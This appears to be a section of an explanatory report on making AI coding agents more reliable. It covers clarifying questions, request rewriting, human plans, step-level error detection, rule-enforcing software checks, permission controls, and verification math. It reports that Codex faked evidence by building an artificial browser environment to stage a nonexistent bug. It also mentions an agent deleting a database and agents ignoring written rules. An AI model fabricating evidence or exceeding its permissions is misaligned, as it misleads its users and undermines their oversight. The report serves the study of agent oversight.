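Sumner's port of Bun relied on a written guide, review agents and limits set by the operating system, but nobody ran the same port without them. Researchers have tested several similar measures against a comparison group. Each has a drawback, usually that it needs extra runs, takes a person's time or rejects good work by mistake.

### Letting the agent ask

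An agent can ask the user about requirements it can't look up. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each task description, leaving out much of the detail. Agents in OpenHands then worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user to question. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full description and a list of the files to change.

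All six models solved significantly more tasks when they could ask questions, up to 74% more than with the short description alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Asking lengthened Sonnet 4's average run from 65 steps to 75, and in real use it would also take up the user's time. Learning which files to change explains little of Sonnet 4's result, because it asked for them in only 12% of tasks and solved 61% of the others.

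In this test, the instructions required agents to ask questions. Without that requirement, the agents hardly ever asked, and most models were poor at telling a complete description from an incomplete one. An agent that always asks will waste the user's time on clear requests. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and incomplete descriptions, the two agents together solved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They asked few questions on simple tasks.

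It also misses some questions it should ask, according to *CONTRA* (2026). That paper's method looks for many possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it chose better questions than Edwards and Schuster's method for all four models tested. The scores measure the quality of the questions but not of the resulting code.

Trials with simulated users also make asking the user questions look easier than it is, because the simulated user has been given the right answer in writing. A real user may not have decided, for example, how the software should handle an empty search until the agent asks.

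### Rules for rewriting the request

Software can also reword a request without consulting the user. Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, searched for rewriting rules that help models solve short programming exercises. One rule turns mathematical symbols into plain English, so that "1 ≤ n ≤ 10^5" becomes "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". The search has five steps:

1. It starts from six handwritten rules.
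2. One model rewrites a batch of exercises according to the rules, and the target model writes code for each.
3. Another model sees which exercises the rewriting fixed, broke or left unsolved, and edits the rules.
4. The edited set survives only if it solves more exercises than its predecessor in a fresh batch of 40.
5. After ten rounds, the software picks the set that does best on 100 exercises it has held back.

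When the model's code fails, the software first rewrites the description using one failed test. If the new code fails too, the software applies the finished rules to the original description.

The small model Codestral-22B failed 190 of 300 contest problems. When it saw the error and corrected its own code, it fixed 15 of them. The rules alone fixed 41, and the two-stage method fixed 49. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed only 72 problems. Self-correction fixed 20 of them, the rules learned on Codestral fixed 26, and the two-stage method with those rules fixed 32. Both methods therefore had a much smaller advantage over self-correction with the stronger model.

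The comparison favours rewriting in two ways. The two-stage method gets two attempts, while self-correction gets one. The researchers also applied the rules only to exercises the model had failed, so the results can't show how many successes the rules would have spoiled. In the earlier experiment with vaguer descriptions, models newly failed about as many contest problems as they newly solved. Testing random rewordings on the same failures would show how much of the gain comes from the rules.

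The case is weaker still for coding agents. One of the four rules that emerged in every setting replaces a required function name with a neutral one. In a real project, this could break other code that calls the function by name, and the hidden tests may call it by name too. RealSWE found that rewording a bug report without changing its information had no effect on agents on average.

### Plans and guidance from people

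Telling an agent to plan brought no clear gain in the experiments described earlier, but a plan written by a person did. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, used 20 tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours on average. They compared four kinds of help with none:

- Test feedback: the agent saw its test results and tried again, for up to three rounds in total.
- Plan: a person wrote the main steps in advance, without code.
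- Guidance: the agent could ask for help up to three times, and a person explained what to do next but refused to write code.
- Plan and guidance together.

| Help | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex: success | Minutes | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: success | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test feedback | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
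| Guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Every kind of help at least doubled the success rate. The differences between the kinds of help are much less certain, because with 20 tasks and three runs of each, the 3.3-point difference between a plan and test feedback for Claude Code amounts to two runs. The plan had a clearer advantage in speed, taking less than half as long as test feedback, not counting the time a person spent writing the plan. Agents with guidance asked for help between two and three times per task, so somebody had to be available throughout.

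The planners probably knew more than an ordinary developer would, since the benchmark's makers had already solved every task. Test feedback gave the agents a similar advantage, because it came from the tests that graded their work. Feedback also carries a risk, as the share of Opus 4.6's runs that left existing features intact fell from 95% to 90% between the second and third rounds.

### Finding the first mistake

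In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Scout, to read every step of a long run because a person can't. They started from 2,518 trajectories in which people had marked the first wrong step. After that step, agents failed the task 69.5% of the time. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

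The researchers suggest that a model like Scout could flag the mistake in time for the agent to back out of it. Such a repair would go roughly like this:

1. The harness saves a copy of the project after every step.
2. The checking model reads the agent's reasoning, its action and the result at each step, and marks the first step that was wrong.
3. The harness restores the copy from just before that step and removes the later steps from the context.
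4. The agent gets a note about the mistake and continues from there.
5. The checking model and the tests examine the new work.

In the earlier example of the website built in the wrong folder, the harness would go back to step 2, and the note would tell the agent to check which folder it was in. Removing the later steps matters because models make more errors when their history contains errors, as Sinha and colleagues found. The procedure can't undo actions outside the saved copy, such as deleting a database at a hosting company.

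Rahman and colleagues present this kind of repair as a future use. They tested a simpler use, in which Scout reads several finished runs of the same task and picks the one most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five runs per task, this raised success from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three runs per task, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing from the same runs, the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 84.3% and 75.8%, so Scout's special training seems to help. The extra runs account for much of the method's cost.

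Repair needs more precision than selection. The best of six general-purpose models found the exact step in fewer than a third of coding and terminal runs, and came within three steps in about half. A harness could allow for this by going back further than the marked step, though it would then repeat some good work. Catching a mistake during the run may be even harder, since the early monitor in Zhao and colleagues' test flagged few failures before lock-in.

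### Turning written rules into software checks

Agents break rules they have read, so another approach is to have software enforce them. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a tool that converts an instruction file into checks. The tool splits the file into single rules and records the headings above each one. A model then uses the headings to restate each rule in full, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. Claude Code writes a small program for each rule that a program can check:

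- For a rule about commands, the program runs in place of the command and refuses forbidden uses. An agent that types `npm run compile` where the file forbids it gets a message that quotes the rule and gives the right procedure.
- For a rule about code style, it searches the code for the forbidden pattern.
- For a rule about structure, it maps which files depend on which and looks for forbidden links.

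If a rule calls for judgment, a model issues a warning but blocks nothing.

Sharma tested the tool on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.2 in OpenCode. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from the developers' guides and settings. All agents had the rules in their context. Two groups also got up to five rounds of feedback, one from a reviewing model and the other from the software checks.

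| | Rules in the prompt only | With a reviewing model | With software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The checks did not appear to harm the agents' main work. Agents solved 22 tasks only with the checks and 9 only without them (p = 0.031). With the checks, agents took about 29% longer per task, not counting the work of creating the checks.

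The compliance figures need more caution because the same checks that corrected the agent also graded it, so any violation they missed counted as compliance. When the reviewing model judged the final code instead, it found no problems in 30.1% of the patches made with the checks and 29.2% of those made without, which is almost the same. The 50.3% is also doubtful because the paper lists identical results for that group under both grading methods, and one set may be a copying mistake.

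The checks also raise false alarms. People agreed with only 83% of a sample of 384 violations that the checks reported in existing code. Sharma deliberately reads unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere. And if a rule is out of date, a check will still enforce it, even if the instructions include Xu and Wu's sentence telling agents to follow the code.

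### Permissions in place of written rules

Some harnesses have built-in controls. In Claude Code, a developer can forbid a command, require approval for it, or restrict access to files and websites. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined how many written security rules such a control could replace, using CLAUDE.md files from 481 public projects. A control counted only if it covered the whole rule without blocking many safe actions.

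| Written rule | Built-in control that covers it |
|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Forbid that command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Require approval for those git commands |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | None, because the controls don't inspect what a commit contains |
| Never merge to main, only the user does that | None, because the controls can't tell the permitted merge from the forbidden one |

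Only 4.4% of the rules had a full match under the strictest standard (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Looser standards raised this to as much as about 16%. Rules with "never" or "must" might or might not have a match, so a developer can't tell from the wording in the file which rules the harness can enforce.

Some of the other rules can still be enforced without relying on the agent to obey them. A separate scanner can look for secrets in each commit, and a team can block every merge by the agent, though that is broader than the rule. Yan counted only controls inside Claude Code, whereas at PocketOS the useful restriction would have been on the token, at the hosting company. The sample is mostly small, recent projects, and the search found about two-thirds of the rules in the files.

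### What a final check can catch

Testing an agent's work before accepting it can reduce the share of accepted changes that are wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a check catches 90% of failures but also rejects 5% of good work. Out of 100 runs, the check accepts 76 of the 80 good results and 2 of the 20 bad ones. About 2.6% of the 78 accepted changes are therefore wrong, compared with 20% without the check. The check also rejects 22 runs, including 4 that were fine.

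This calculation assumes that the check catches every kind of failure equally well. If the agent misreads the request and the check is based on the same misreading, the check will accept the mistake. The table shows the result if the check catches none of those failures but 90% of the rest.

| Failures due to a shared misunderstanding | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
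|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 5 of 20 | 76 | 6.5 | 7.9% |
| 10 of 20 | 76 | 11 | 12.6% |
| 20 of 20 | 76 | 20 | 20.8% |

In the last row, the check is worse than useless, because all it does is throw away good work.

When one agent checks another, both may misunderstand the request in the same way. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 requests as incomplete, meaning that they leave out a requirement that most of the models passing the official tests also skipped. A second agent given the same request may well skip it too. A stricter test doesn't always solve the problem. In two of these tasks, a new test rejected every run that had passed, but it enforced only one of two sensible readings. More prompting may not help either, as it failed to fix misinterpretations in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of 50 tasks. Someone has to ask the user which reading is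 right and write the test from the answer.

Even without a shared misunderstanding, today's AI judges are far from the 90% and 5% in the example. Rahman and colleagues had general-purpose models judge 600 software runs, about half of them failures. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but the published figures imply that it also rejected about 55% of the good runs. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only about 17% of the good runs but caught just 32% of the failures. With the same agent as before, GPT-5.5 would reject 60 of every 100 runs, and about 9% of the work it accepted would be wrong. With Opus 4.6, 17% of the accepted work would be wrong, only slightly less than with no check.

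### Running the task again

A developer can rerun the agent on any task whose result the check rejects. If the agent fails at random, nearly every task has an accepted result after a few attempts, and still only 2.6% of those results are wrong.

Retrying rejected work does badly if the agent always fails the same 20 tasks. Each bad attempt has a 10% chance of passing the check. If the check's errors are independent and the agent gets up to five attempts per task, about 8 of the 20 tasks end with bad work being accepted, and the share of accepted work that is wrong rises to about 9%. Agents on METR's tasks tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so repeated rejections are a reason to hand the task to a person.

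Repeated runs also don't help with tasks the agent is unable to solve. Opus 4.6 solved 25% of LongCLI-Bench tasks at least once in three runs, so even choosing the best run for each task couldn't have done better than that. With a human plan, a single run succeeded 58.3% of the time.

### One engineer's experience with testing

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Dan Luu, who ran the Zstandard experiment, describes a way of working that relies on tests. Luu spent a decade at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 computers generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Nobody reviewed code by default, and by Luu's account the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu now applies this approach to code written by agents.

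In randomised testing, a program generates many inputs and checks that the results obey a general rule, such as that unpacking a compressed file returns the original. Luu finds that agents can write such a program for most projects and that it often exposes serious bugs within minutes. But the programs miss basic cases unless a person directs the agent, and Luu thinks the ordinary tests that agents write by default are poor.

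Luu also learned not to accept an agent's own evidence. When asked to find the change that had introduced a bug, Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. Luu has several other agents independently check each bug report from an agent, which cuts false alarms substantially but uses more tokens.

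This is one engineer's account, and Centaur also differed from most software companies in having as many test engineers as designers. Luu did test a popular piece of advice, "caveman mode", which makes an agent write in very few words. After two runs of one task with GPT-5.5, it seemed to cut the average cost from $40.38 to $12.45. After 50 runs, the averages were $24.21 without it and $17.97 with it. Caveman mode produced slightly better code on that task but probably worse code on two others. Across more models and settings, the differences were too small for Luu to bother using it.
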